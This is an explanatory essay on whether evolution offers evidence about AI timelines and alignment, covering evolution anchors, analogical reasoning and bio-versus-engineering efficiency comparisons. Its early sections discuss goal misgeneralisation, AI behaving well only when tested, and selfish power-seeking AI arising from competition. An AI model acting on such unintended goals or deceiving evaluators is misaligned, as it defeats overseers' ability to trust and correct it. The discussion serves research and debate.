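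*IABIED Book Review*, a 2026 review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), gives two of Hubinger's explanations for such a mismatch. Several goals may lead to the same behaviour during training, so the search cannot distinguish between them. The search may also favour the simplest goal. For example, avoiding pain and hunger is simpler for an animal than working out how to have the most descendants.

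Neither explanation depends on genes, and researchers have produced the same kind of mismatch in a computer game. In 2022 they trained an AI to collect a coin that was always at the end of the level, so reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward. When they moved the coin to random places, the AI still ran to the end and rarely got the coin.

Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to reach a much stronger conclusion. They tell a story in which two aliens watch early humans and try to predict what their descendants will want. One expects people to eat only what is nutritious and to have sex only to produce children. The other correctly expects them to care about tasty food for its own sake, since people now eat sucralose, a sweetener with no calories. From this and other arguments, they conclude that an advanced AI's preferences will be "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with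 our own, no matter how it was trained".

The best reason to use evolution as well as experiments like the one with the coin is that those experiments involve much simpler systems. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, the pessimist says that human evolution is our only example of an outer search producing a general intelligence. The game-playing AI had no information about how it was trained, but people now understand genetic fitness very well, and most of them still don't try to maximise it. So a system can learn what its training favoured without adopting it as a goal.

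### Replies to the argument about goals

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns in its life. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter in the network that produces the behaviour. They compare natural selection to training one algorithm that then trains a second, where we would naturally find it hard to predict how the second will behave. (They founded Mechanize, an AI company, and say that their critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world.)

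*The evolution argument sucks*, a 2026 post, extends this argument. Genes would have to build a brain that ends up wanting something as abstract as genetic fitness, whatever happens to its owner while growing up. That may be impossible for any genome of a reasonable size. If it is, evolution's failure to do it is very weak evidence about whether engineers can give a network a particular goal by training the network directly.

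In an earlier post, Pope gave another reason why evolution couldn't have made our ancestors value genetic fitness. They had no concept of it, so none of them could have valued it, and natural selection can't favour a trait that nobody has. Language models, by contrast, read a great deal about what people value. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* notes that Claude Opus 4.5 can define genetic fitness accurately, but warns that a model can understand what its developers want without adopting it as a goal.

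Developers can also respond to mistakes in a way that natural selection could not. *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* discusses ice cream, Yudkowsky's example of a desire that evolution didn't intend. Humans evolved in an environment without ice cream, so natural selection could not act against a taste for it. Developers can give a model new opportunities to misbehave and penalise it when it does.

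This is a real advantage, but it covers only the temptations that developers think of and can test. Yudkowsky and Soares worry most about situations that arise after an AI becomes too powerful to correct. Barnett and colleagues answer that AI will pass through many intermediate levels of power, so developers will see problems and fix them along the way. This is reassuring only to the extent that the earlier problems resemble the later ones, and we can't learn whether they do from evolution or from gradient descent in general.

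Human goals may also be closer to genetic fitness than the argument suggests. *The evolution argument sucks* points out that most people want future people like themselves to exist, and that human drives led to industrial civilisation and a huge rise in population. A commenter replied that we have far more babies than we would by chance, but far fewer than we could. Whether that counts as success depends on how closely we need goals to match fitness.

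### Learning within one human life

Pope, as well as Barnett and colleagues, think training an AI is closer to what a brain does within one lifetime than to evolution. Both training and lifetime learning act directly on the network that produces behaviour. Pope adds that natural selection produced our species only once, whereas billions of people have each learned their values under somewhat different conditions. We can also study people as they learn, but we have to guess at what natural selection favoured hundreds of thousands of years ago.

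Those billions of cases are less varied than their number suggests. Everyone has nearly the same genome and much the same brain circuits for pleasure and pain. One of Pope's readers asked him about a snake with human intelligence that grew up in human society. Pope agreed that the snake would probably come to value very different things, because different experiences would feel rewarding to it. So we can use the human cases to study how values vary with upbringing, but they are weak evidence of how values would differ in a learner with quite different rewards.

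Barnett and colleagues give the example of a child who grows up in a culture where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral. We can predict that the child will probably come to agree, and they conclude that "you do get what you train for".

Pope doesn't go that far. He imagines a button that would give someone the greatest possible pleasure for the rest of their life but kill a member of their family. Most people would refuse to press it, even though pleasure, in a sense, trained their brains. They have learned to care about their family, and that care no longer depends on the reward that helped produce it. So learned goals can differ from the training reward here too, but they are familiar goals that we can largely explain from the person's experience.

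### Wild animals and dogs

Dan Hendrycks, another AI safety researcher, compares natural selection with the whole AI industry. He argued in 2023 that AI systems will evolve as companies copy the most successful ones, and that this competition will favour selfish systems that seek power. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's view that natural selection occurs when three conditions hold: individuals differ, some of these differences affect survival and reproduction, and offspring inherit them.

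Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that dogs met all three conditions while people were breeding them. Owners often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, so meek dogs had an advantage. Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, but we need to know this to predict whether selection will favor selfishness.

AI development also differs from wild evolution because companies borrow ideas from their competitors, and engineers can replace a whole design and have some idea beforehand of what will happen. Boudry and Friederich consider this foresight the most important difference.

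Boudry and Friederich use "domesticated" to mean only that people decide which AI systems get copied. They don't claim that a domesticated AI would be safe, since some breeders wanted fighting dogs and an army might want AI weapons. If AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision, and the copies varied, they would be like domestic animals that had gone feral. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that natural selection could then produce selfish and dangerous AI.

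Breeding is a useful comparison partly because breeders didn't know how their animals and plants worked. They sometimes got traits they hadn't looked for, and several potato varieties turned out to be poisonous. Darwin, whom the paper quotes, noted that people can select only for "external and visible characters". Developers have a similar problem if an AI behaves well only because it knows they are testing it. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI must already be selfish to deceive people for selfish reasons, so selection doesn't explain how it became selfish. That is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but the coin experiment showed that training can give a system an unintended goal without any competition between systems.

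*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* applies the comparison to training itself. Developers choose a model's training data and rewards, much as breeders choose which behaviour to encourage. Parents have less control because they can't change what a child's brain finds rewarding, which can include bullying or cheating. In another respect, gradient descent is more like learning in a brain, because neither depends on waiting for useful mutations, as breeding does.

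Even a well-bred animal might have goals that would be dangerous in something much more powerful. The post's hypothetical example is superintelligent dogs that replace humanity with ideal owners who never tire of playing with them. The post also mentions a result that a small amount of training on one kind of bad behaviour changes a model's character in many other situations, which neither breeding nor human learning would lead us to expect.

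### What each comparison supports

Whether AI training is compared with natural selection or with human learning, the comparison supports the conclusion that a trained system's goals can differ from its training objective. The coin experiment showed the same for gradient descent itself, and *The evolution argument sucks* accepts this conclusion too. But to conclude that a mismatch is not just possible but nearly certain, Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that developers have as little control over a network as natural selection has over an adult mind.

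If the researchers are evolution's counterpart, that kind of control describes their position poorly. They write the code, as natural selection shapes the genome, but they also choose everything the network learns from and can correct it during training. If gradient descent is the counterpart, the comparison is weaker still, because gradient descent directly controls the parameters. But it can influence what a model learns while in use only through the parameters it set earlier. A model that learned a great deal this way would be more like an animal, and its goals could change in ways its training did not prepare it for.

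The strongest conclusions hold if developers build AGI by an automated search over designs, in which every candidate learns from scratch and is then deleted. The evolution anchor would then directly estimate the computation needed. Pope says such a search would necessarily produce a sudden jump once the candidates could pass on what they had learned, and that we should expect their goals to have little to do with the objective of the search. He doesn't expect anyone to build AGI this way, because developers get much better results from the same computation by training one large model.

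## What must be shown before a fact about evolution counts as evidence about AI

Shimi and Cannell each thought the other side had to make its case first. A burden of proof combines several rules, and people who argue about one may have different rules in mind. In a criminal trial, the prosecutor has to argue first, the court treats the defendant as innocent if the prosecutor fails, and the jury has to be sure beyond reasonable doubt. A civil claimant also has to argue first and loses by default, but only has to show that the claim is more likely true than false.

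In the same way, two people could agree that forecasters have to justify using evolution, but disagree about how good the justification must be. The three assignments in the 2021 thread differ in more than one of these rules:

| | Who has to argue first | What they have to show | What to believe if they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shimi | Anyone who predicts AI from evolution | The two paths are connected closely enough for one to predict the other | Evolution's cost gives only a limit too high to be useful |
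| Cannell | Anyone who rejects such predictions | Engineers' knowledge of brains doesn't link the two results | Facts about brains are relevant to AI |
| Karnofsky | Anyone who predicts that AI will arrive early | There are strong positive reasons for the early date | AI will arrive somewhat later than the estimates suggest |

Karnofsky's rule applies to any early forecast, whether it is based on evolution, economics or a survey. He said that he and Cotra both move their estimates towards later dates for "generic 'burden of proof' reasons", and that he does this more than she does. His median date was about 2060, ten years later than the one in her report. Someone could accept both his rule and Shimi's, and the two would count against different people.

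A forecaster who refuses to use evolution still has some belief about how much computation AGI will need, and that belief needs reasons too. A jury, by contrast, can acquit without deciding how likely it is that the defendant did it. Karnofsky thought the report was most useful to people who start from the common feeling that AI is nowhere close. Shimi had already changed his mind because of GPT-3, and said the report hadn't moved him at all. He complained that work on AI timelines tends to make many assumptions and reach conclusions weaker than those assumptions.

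Another commenter suggested that Yudkowsky was asking how much evidence a forecaster needs before writing down any numbers, while Karnofsky was asking how much other evidence a reader needs before ignoring those numbers.

### The 2008 argument about abstractions

Hanson and Yudkowsky had an earlier version of this dispute in November 2008, when they debated, on a blog they both wrote for, whether an AI that could improve itself would suddenly become extremely powerful. Hanson wanted to reason from earlier jumps in the rate of growth, which came with the first humans, farming and industry. Yudkowsky thought none of these was similar enough to self-improving AI to be a guide.

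Hanson said it was up to Yudkowsky to show how his concepts led to his conclusion, because Yudkowsky had worked them out for himself and few other people had used them. Hanson said his own concepts came from the study of economic growth, where thousands of researchers had tested them over decades. When Yudkowsky didn't respond to this, Hanson wrote out Yudkowsky's argument himself in order to answer it.

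Hanson's post "Abstraction, Not Analogy" argues that every comparison ignores some details, and that which details matter depends on the question. We need a hammer's volume and mass to work out how hard it is to carry around, and its texture and colour to decide whether it would look good on a wall. Comparing a hammer with a mask because they have similar colours is superficial if we want to carry them, but sensible if we want to hang them up. In an earlier comment on *surface analogies and deep causes*, Hanson said that similarities that seem superficial to one person may be causal to someone who knows the right theory.

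Yudkowsky replied in *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008) that grouping human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under one word already assumed most of the conclusion, and that Hanson should explain where the grouping came from. We can predict that Socrates will die from drinking hemlock because other people have died from it. We can also predict it from how one of hemlock's chemicals affects the nerves that control muscles, even if nobody has ever drunk hemlock.

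He also found a gap in Hanson's account of the hammer. Shape affects how hard something is to carry. For example, a thin pin ten feet long has little volume but is very awkward to carry. We notice this by imagining carrying the pin, so we use causal reasoning to learn which features matter.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than they seemed to, since both thought that the features being compared must be relevant to the question. But Hanson trusted a concept because it had a good record, while Yudkowsky wanted a causal explanation. A reader pointed out that Yudkowsky's favourite concept, the "optimization process", was as broad as Hanson's, since it covers both natural selection and human designers. Shimi's image of evolution and research as two paths through one space is similarly broad, because it already groups them together.

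Two cases can also be more or less alike. In the dialogue *The Outside View's Domain*, one speaker says that if you have seen many people sleep, you can be fairly confident that the next person will sleep for about eight hours. You should be less confident that a cat will. Evolution and AI differ more than people and cats do, so a forecaster who reasons from one to the other has reason to make the prediction vaguer, but perhaps not to give it up.

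### What makes an analogy a good one

Counting the similarities between two things doesn't work very well as a way to predict further ones. John Stuart Mill thought that each similarity makes another a little more probable, unless we know that the first is irrelevant. But the philosopher Peter Achinstein noticed that "has the same colour as", among swans, has the same logical properties as "has the same length as", among lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but this gives us no reason to expect lines of the same length to do so.

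According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), nobody has found an acceptable general rule for drawing conclusions from analogies. The philosopher John Norton thinks there isn't one, because each good analogy relies on facts about its own subject. For example, Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, and concluded they were mountain tops. This was a good inference because light and shadow work the same way on the moon as on Earth. Bartha (2020) agrees that there is no universal formula but thinks we can still have useful tests.

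Mary Hesse proposed three such tests in 1966:

- The two cases have observable similarities.
- In the case we know about, those similarities have a causal connection with the feature we want to transfer.
- We don't know of any essential feature of the first case that is missing from the second.

Physicists once developed the theory of heat by comparing heat to a flowing fluid. Hesse thought this analogy became unacceptable when physicists discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

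Hesse's tests may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin noted that lightning shared twelve properties with the electricity in his laboratory. Metal points attracted that electricity, so he predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too, even though he knew of no causal connection between the twelve properties and attraction to points. Hesse's third test also treats a feature as essential or inessential regardless of the conclusion being drawn, although a difference that undermines one conclusion may not affect another.

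Bartha's version fixes this by starting with the conclusion. He asks for a clear connection, in the known case, between the similarities and the feature we want to infer in the new one. He then asks whether the same connection could hold in the new case, or whether we know of a difference that would break it. For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with the same perimeter, so we might guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with the same surface area. To test the analogy, Bartha would list everything the proof about rectangles uses and check whether any of it fails in three dimensions.

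We can apply these tests to the simple argument that because evolution used about 10^41 operations to produce human intelligence, engineers will need about as many.

Even in evolution, the computation used is only weakly connected to the difficulty of the problem, which undermines this argument. Cotra's figure depends largely on how many worms were alive. If the oceans had held ten times as many, the figure would have been 10^42, but we would have no reason to think that intelligence was ten times harder to find. The connection could also fail for AI, because evolution kept only the survivors' genes and engineers keep much more.

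The same facts better support the claim that engineers will need *at most* about 10^41 operations. For that, we need to show only that a search of this size found intelligence. Engineers still differ from evolution in having foresight, but that difference now makes the conclusion safer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of a difference that helps in this way. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests there might be simple life on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today. But the analogy gives better support for life on Mars then than now, because cold makes life harder.

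Only differences that would make a rerun of evolution fail, such as bad luck or a missing environment, could weaken the argument about a maximum.

Many analogies, even good ones, show only that an idea is worth investigating. In 1785 Thomas Reid listed several ways in which other planets are like the Earth, and concluded only that it was "not unreasonable" to think they might have life. A forecaster may want a probability, which is harder to get from an analogy. Part of the problem is that everybody already knows that evolution produced intelligent animals, so hearing the analogy gives them no new evidence. It can still affect their starting belief, and so help determine the default that the two sides are arguing about.

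### The extrapolator's circle

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they test drugs on animals. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* describes the philosopher Daniel Steel's account of it. Steel wanted to know when we can transfer a causal claim from one setting to a different one.

He described a circular problem that is hard to avoid. To know whether mice are a good model for a drug's effects on people, we need to know whether the drug works in a similar way in people. But if we already knew how it works in people, we wouldn't need to study it in mice.

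Steel's solution is to use a comparison that requires less knowledge of people than the full answer would. *Models and mechanisms* calls the method comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the steps by which something has its effect in an animal, then check the steps where animals and people are most likely to differ. They can often focus on the later steps, because any earlier difference that matters should show up there too.

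One of Steel's examples is aflatoxin, a poison made by moulds. Rats process it in much the same way as people do, but mice don't. Researchers could discover this without knowing whether aflatoxin gives people cancer, and it gave them a reason to take the results in rats more seriously than those in mice.

*Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* compares this method with three others, using research on heart disease and the development of statins. It concludes that an inference is more reliable the more directly researchers can show that the mechanisms are alike. All four methods have rough equivalents for evolution and AI:

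- **Enumerative induction** means generalising from many cases. We could look at other problems that evolution and engineers have both solved, and see how often the solutions or the costs were similar.
- **Comparative process tracing** would mean comparing natural selection with AI research or training step by step, and checking the steps that affect the conclusion.
- **Phylogenetic reasoning** uses shared ancestry. AI has no ancestors in the biological sense, but if engineers copied part of a brain, we have a similar reason to expect a resemblance in that part.
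- **Robustness reasoning** means checking whether several different models agree. A conclusion that holds for octopuses, crows and humans is safer than one that holds for humans alone.

Steel has also suggested looking for marks that a shared mechanism would leave and that would be unlikely to appear by coincidence. An unusual feature found in both brains and artificial networks could be such a mark, provided that nobody copied it from brains into the networks.

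The circle is harder to escape for AGI than for drugs, because pharmacologists can study human cells but nobody can study a finished AGI. Researchers can study current AI systems instead, but this helps only if AGI will be like them in the relevant way.

People who reject the comparison face the same circularity. They would need to know a good deal about AGI to know that it will differ from brains in ways that greatly affect its cost. Both sides should therefore prefer arguments that depend on as little knowledge of AGI as possible. The argument for a maximum cost is one of these, because it doesn't assume any particular design.

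### How much a correlation would help

We can use a simple model to see how strong the link would have to be. Let X be the base-10 logarithm of the number of operations evolution used, and Y the base-10 logarithm of the number engineers will need. Suppose our uncertainty about X and Y is jointly normal with correlation r, and each has a standard deviation of 6. For each, there is then about a two-thirds chance that the true value is within 6 orders of magnitude of our best guess.

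If we then learn X exactly, the standard deviation of Y becomes

6 × √(1 − r²)

Our best guess for Y also moves by r times the amount by which X surprised us. Here are the results if X turns out to be 6 orders of magnitude higher than we expected:

| Correlation r | Increase in our best guess for Y | Remaining standard deviation of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 5.7 |
| 0.6 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
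| 0.9 | 5.4 | 2.6 |

A correlation of 0.3 leaves us almost as uncertain as before. To halve the uncertainty, we would need a correlation of about 0.87. Even a correlation of 0.9 would leave a standard deviation of 2.6 orders of magnitude. If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, and nothing else changed, that spread would equal about 22 years in either direction.

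In practice we don't learn X exactly, because estimates of evolution's computation depend on how much detail a simulated neuron needs. If the estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 3 orders of magnitude, a true correlation of 0.6 is only as useful as one of 0.54. The standard deviation of Y then falls to 5.1 instead of 4.8.

Judging by the model, Shimi and Cannell can both be right about the burden of proof. Shimi asked for enough similarity "to extract a lot of info" from evolution. That would take a correlation near 0.9, and forecasters should have to argue for such a strong claim. But someone who says that evolution provides no information is claiming that the correlation is zero, which also needs an argument. A sceptic could more easily defend the claim that the correlation is probably small.

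### A maximum without a correlation

We couldn't infer from a high correlation between X and Y whether engineers will need more or less computation than evolution. Similarly, house prices in two towns can rise and fall together even if houses in one town always cost ten times as much.

We can also have a maximum without assuming any correlation. Suppose that the cost of every method other than rerunning evolution has nothing at all to do with X. If a rerun would work at cost X, Y still can't be more than X. (This does make Y depend on X a little, since a low X would rule out high values of Y, but that is a result of the argument and we didn't have to assume it.)

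To use evolution as evidence about AI, we only need some confidence that engineers can do at least as well as evolution. Suppose your best guess is that building AGI will take 10^38 operations, with a standard deviation of 6 orders of magnitude. You would then give a 31% chance to it taking more than 10^41. If evolution used 10^41 operations and you become 90% confident that engineers can do at least as well, the chance that AGI takes more than 10^41 can be at most 10%.

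The other 21 percentage points have to go below 10^41, but the argument doesn't determine where. Your median stays at 10^38 if you put them all just below 10^41, and falls to about 10^36 if you increase every probability below 10^41 by the same factor.

One commenter on Karnofsky's reply suggested spreading the probability of AGI evenly over the orders of magnitude between the computation available now and the maximum. Each would get 5% if there were 20 orders of magnitude and 2.5% if there were 40, so the size of the maximum matters. A sceptic objected that 5% each gives a 20% chance of AGI from the next four orders of magnitude, even though a search as blind as evolution would still be hopeless with that much computation. The commenter replied that 20% was a reasonable guess for someone with no other information. The objection is good if we consider only rerunning evolution, but other methods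 might succeed in that range, and an even spread is one way to allow for methods we know nothing about. Evolution still gives us no special reason to choose an even spread as the default.

### Correlation when intelligence evolved only once

A correlation normally describes many pairs, such as the heights of fathers and their sons. For human-level intelligence, we have one case from evolution, and engineers haven't finished building one, so we can't calculate a correlation.

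We could get more pairs by using other problems, such as flight and vision. For each problem, we would estimate how hard it was for evolution and for engineers, then see whether the problems that were hard for one were also hard for the other. We would have to decide which problems belong in the same group as intelligence, and Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about this kind of decision.

We can also use r to describe our own uncertainty. If you learned that evolution had needed a million times (6 orders of magnitude) less computation than you thought, and you then lowered your estimate of what engineers would need by 2 orders of magnitude, you would in effect be using a correlation of about one third. Someone else might use a different correlation without making an arithmetic mistake, but each of you can ask the other for reasons.

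A single case can still be useful. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that scientists can sometimes generalise from one experiment if they control the materials and understand the background well enough. Evolution is a poor example of this, because nobody controlled it and we could only have found ourselves on a planet where it succeeded. Support for a substantial correlation therefore has to come from other problems or a comparison of mechanisms.

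Someone who knows very little about r shouldn't assume it is zero. Suppose you think r is equally likely to be 0 or 0.6. If X turns out to be 6 orders of magnitude higher than you expected, your best guess for Y should go up by 1.8, which is halfway between the two results in the table. Your guess should stay the same only if you are certain that r is zero or think a negative correlation is as likely as a positive one.

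The amount of computation evolution used could be negatively correlated with the amount engineers need. If a longer evolutionary search produced brains that were more worth copying, engineers might need less computation. But anyone who relied on this would have to defend a particular theory of how evolution and engineering are linked.

### When the question is what to do

One commenter told Karnofsky that the burden of proof may be reversed when the question is what to do rather than what to believe. The commenter argued that people who expect AI to take more than a generation can easily put off preparing for it and will be in trouble if they are wrong, while people who prepare early will be better off even if AI arrives later than they thought. The commenter therefore put the burden on those who want to do nothing. Karnofsky agreed, and said that he often acts as if AI were 10 to 15 years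 away, although his median estimate was about 40 years, partly because his work would probably make more difference if AI did come that soon.

How strong the evidence must be depends on how many resources the action requires. Suppose that preparing takes 1 unit of resources and would prevent a loss of 20 units if AI arrives early. Preparing is then worthwhile if the chance of an early arrival is more than 5%, so even weak evidence from biology could justify it. If preparing takes 10 units, the chance has to be more than 50%, and justifying it would take a much better argument.

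## Problems that both evolution and engineers have solved

Natural selection and engineers have both produced things that fly, detect light, pump fluids or store energy. If engineers usually arrive at designs like nature's, or at machines about as efficient as animals, we have some reason to expect the same of AI.

### How similar the principles are

TRIZ, a Russian system for solving technical problems, treats most of them as conflicts in which improving one feature makes another worse. A thicker bridge, for example, is stronger but also heavier. TRIZ has a table with 39 features down the side and the same 39 along the top, and each cell lists principles that inventors have used to resolve the conflict between the row's feature and the column's. The 40 principles include dividing an object into parts and doing some of the work in advance.

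Vincent, Bogatyreva and colleagues (2006), in *Biomimetics*, used this system to compare technology with biology. They reduced the table to six fields: substance, structure, energy, information, space and time. They then built a matching table for living things, which covers 500 biological phenomena and 270 functions, according to *The Advanced BioTRIZ Method Based on LTE and MPV*. They found only 12% similarity between the principles that engineers and organisms use to resolve the same kinds of conflict.

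Technology and biology differed mainly in their use of energy. *Organismal Design and Biomimetics* reports that technology relied on energy about 60% of the time and biology about 5%. Organisms rely more on structure and information. An engineer who needs a tougher material may develop a new one in a furnace, whereas an organism, as *A theoretical basis for biomimetics* (2005) describes it, rearranges a few materials it already has. AI developers have worked more like engineers, often improving their models by using more computation and therefore more power.

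The 12% figure is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. If shipbuilding and electrical engineering also shared only 12% of their principles, biology would differ from engineering no more than these two fields differ from each other. The result also depends on someone's judgement about which principle each solution illustrates. A bird and an aeroplane both stay up by pushing air downwards, but only the bird flaps, so they could count as using the same principle or different ones. And the list of principles came from technology, so it may not describe organisms well.

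Bogatyrev and Bogatyreva (2009), in *TRIZ Evolution Trends in Biological and Technological Design Strategies*, suggest that the difference arises because people developed technology to adapt the environment to their needs, while organisms mostly have to adapt themselves to the environment. If that is right, we should expect engineers to keep choosing different principles from nature's, and the low similarity is some evidence that AI will not have a brain's design. The low similarity is not evidence about how well AI will perform, because two machines can work on different principles and be equally good.

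### Flight

The research group AI Impacts compared flying animals with flying machines because it wanted to know what to expect of AI relative to brains. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) uses two measures. One is how far something flies on a given amount of energy, and the other multiplies that distance by the flyer's mass. Here are the central estimates for five of the eleven cases:

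| Flyer | Distance per kilojoule | Mass × distance per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 350 km | 0.21 kg·m |
| Wandering albatross | 240 m | 2.2 kg·m |
| Spirit of Butt's Farm (model plane) | 32 m | 0.12 kg·m |
| Wright Flyer | 13 cm | 0.042 kg·m |
| Boeing 747-400 | 2 mm | 0.61 kg·m |

In distance per kilojoule (roughly the energy in a quarter of a raspberry), the butterfly beats the best of these machines, a model plane that crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of petrol, by a factor of 3,000 to 20,000. But the butterfly weighs only about half a gram. When we take mass into account, the best animal is the albatross and the best machine is the 747, and the albatross is only 2 to 8 times better. The spread across all eleven cases also shrinks, from more than eight orders of magnitude to less than two. *Flights of wonder*, a short post about the project, concludes that "Evolution mostly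 won."

In 2022 AI Impacts reversed its conclusion after adding to its comparison the Airbus Zephyr S, a solar-powered drone that weighs about as much as a person. The drone scores 111.7 kg·m per joule, about 50 times the albatross's score (AI Impacts 2020, updated version).

*Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (AI Impacts, 2022) calculates that score by dividing the length of a 56,000-kilometre flight by the energy in one battery charge. But the drone recharged from sunlight during the flight, so it used far more energy than that. AI Impacts also says the flight took 26 days, but it seems to have misread the US Army article it quotes. The article gives 26 days as the old record and says the new flight more than doubled it, with 1,500 hours (about 62 days) in the air.

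If the drone emptied its battery every night, it used about 62 charges, and its score falls to about 1.8 kg·m per joule. This is slightly below the albatross's score, and would be lower still if we counted the sunlight that drove the motors during the day. AI Impacts is consistent in excluding energy taken from the surroundings, since it also leaves out the wind energy that albatrosses use. But a solar plane gets nearly all its energy from its surroundings, so this rule leaves almost nothing to measure.

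For carrying weight, the best animals and the best machines are probably within a factor of ten of each other. AI Impacts suggests that this narrow range may reflect something about the problem itself, in which case more effort might not improve the scores much. It also warns that the sample is small and that neither the animals nor the machines were optimized for these measures; an albatross, for example, also has to dive, breed and feed its young.

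Early aeroplanes may be a better guide to the first AGI than modern airliners, because engineers built a working machine long before they built one that came close to a bird's efficiency. The Wright Flyer was about 50 times less efficient than an albatross, while the 747 is less than 4 times worse.

### Kidneys, eyes and solar panels

Cotra's report needed an estimate of this kind of gap. She put the brain at about 10^15 operations per second and assumed that a transformative AI would probably need about ten times as many, partly because human technology tends to be less efficient than nature's. Rough comparisons for other organs and machines give an idea of whether ten is reasonable:

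| Task | Nature | Technology | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capturing sunlight | Plants store a few per cent of it | Solar panels convert about 20% | Technology up to 10 times better |
| Lifting | A 4 kg arm lifts 20 kg | A 20 kg robot arm lifts 5 kg | Technology 20 times worse |
| Pumping blood | The heart's main chamber uses 2 watts | An artificial heart uses less than 50 watts | Technology up to 25 times worse |
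| Cleaning blood | Two kidneys use about 6 watts | Dialysis averages about 150 watts | Technology 25 times worse |
| Computing | A brain does 10^15 operations per second on 20 watts | A 2017 Nvidia chip does 5 × 10^13 on 300 watts | Technology 300 times worse |
| Detecting light | The human eye | A 2003 camera sensor | Technology 1,000 to 10,000 times worse |

With flight included, the middle value is about 25 times worse than nature, so Cotra's factor of ten is slightly optimistic but reasonable. The engineers' results cluster loosely, with most between 4 and 300 times worse than nature, though the full range covers four or five orders of magnitude.

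Several of these numbers depend heavily on one assumption. Kidneys use much more energy for their weight than most organs do, so estimating their energy use from their share of the body's weight would give too low a figure, about half a watt, and make dialysis look 300 times worse than kidneys. The gap for computing depends on the estimate for the brain. With Moravec's figure of 10^13 operations per second instead of 10^15, the same chip is only 3 times worse than the brain.

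The figure of 10,000 for the eye comes from multiplying three shortfalls. The sensor used about 10 times as much power as the eye, responded about 10 times more slowly and was about 100 times less precise. This probably overstates the gap, because it assumes the eye performs at its best in every respect at once. For example, we see fine detail only in the centre of our vision, and much less of it in dim light.

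The choice of measure can even change which side wins. Kevlar is about three times as strong as a spider's dragline silk, but the silk absorbs about three times as much energy before it breaks. Solar panels convert sunlight better than leaves do, but plants are much cheaper to make. The fastest-growing water plants double in about half a day. A solar installation that costs $1 per watt, and sells electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, needs 20,000 hours of full sun to earn back its price. At five hours a day this takes 11 years, about 8,000 times as long as the plants. (A price also covers wages and profits, so this exaggerates the difference in energy.)

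The way people choose cases makes the clustering look tighter than it is. An artificial organ that needed a thousand times as much energy as the real one would be useless to a patient, so nobody builds it and it never enters the comparison. No one has made a full replacement for the liver, partly because researchers don't understand everything it does. The comparisons also leave out problems that only one side has solved, such as flying faster than sound or growing a complex structure from a seed.

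AI Impacts planned a project that would have reduced this bias. Its *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) lists 32 problems in advance, from jumping and balancing to producing sound and sticking to surfaces. For each, the group intended to record how long engineers took to go from half of nature's performance to matching it and then doubling it, and how similar the first successful design was to nature's. These are the right questions for anyone forecasting AI, but the project description still gives no results.

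The result of a comparison also depends on its date. An ordinary processor in 2000 did about 500 million operations per second on 20 watts. The 2017 chip in the table does nearly 7,000 times as many operations for the same energy. In 2000, brains would have appeared about two million times as energy-efficient as computers, and in a few decades computers may be far ahead. If Anyone Builds It's *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* argues that living things are nowhere near the theoretical limits of energy efficiency or material strength. If so, there is no general reason for engineers to stop near nature's level, and some of the clustering may only reflect when people made the comparison.

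The table is also hard to apply to AI because it compares energy and weight, while Cotra's factor of ten applies to the number of operations a mind needs. A chip can do arithmetic efficiently even if its software wastes much of it. Applying the table to software therefore requires a second analogy, from how well engineers build hardware to how well they design algorithms. The table can't support the evolution anchor either, because it compares finished products and doesn't record how much searching evolution or engineers did to find them.

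### Which abilities came first

In *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or draughts fairly easily, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. People now call this Moravec's paradox.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been under pressure to see and move well for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of our brains are highly refined for these tasks, and we do them without noticing the effort. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Moravec thought it seems hard because selection has had so little time to make us good at it, not because it is especially hard in itself. We misjudge which tasks will be hard for machines because we go by how hard they feel to us.

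If this is right, forecasters could use the order in which evolution found abilities to predict the order in which engineers will, by reversing it so that the oldest abilities come last. A reliable negative correlation would be as useful to them as a positive one.

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky used the same observation against Moravec's own forecast, remarking that the supercomputers of 1988 could not match a spider's agility and vision.

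Rough arithmetic shows how strong this objection is. A jumping spider has perhaps 100,000 neurons, about a millionth as many as a person. If a human brain does 10^13 operations per second, as Moravec thought, a spider's does about 10^7. The fastest computers in 1988 could do more than 10^9, at least a hundred times as many, and they still couldn't see or move like a spider. Having enough hardware to run a spider's brain did not make it easy to find the program. But this doesn't count against the evolution anchor, which estimates how much computation it takes to find the program and would lead us to expect the search to be hard.

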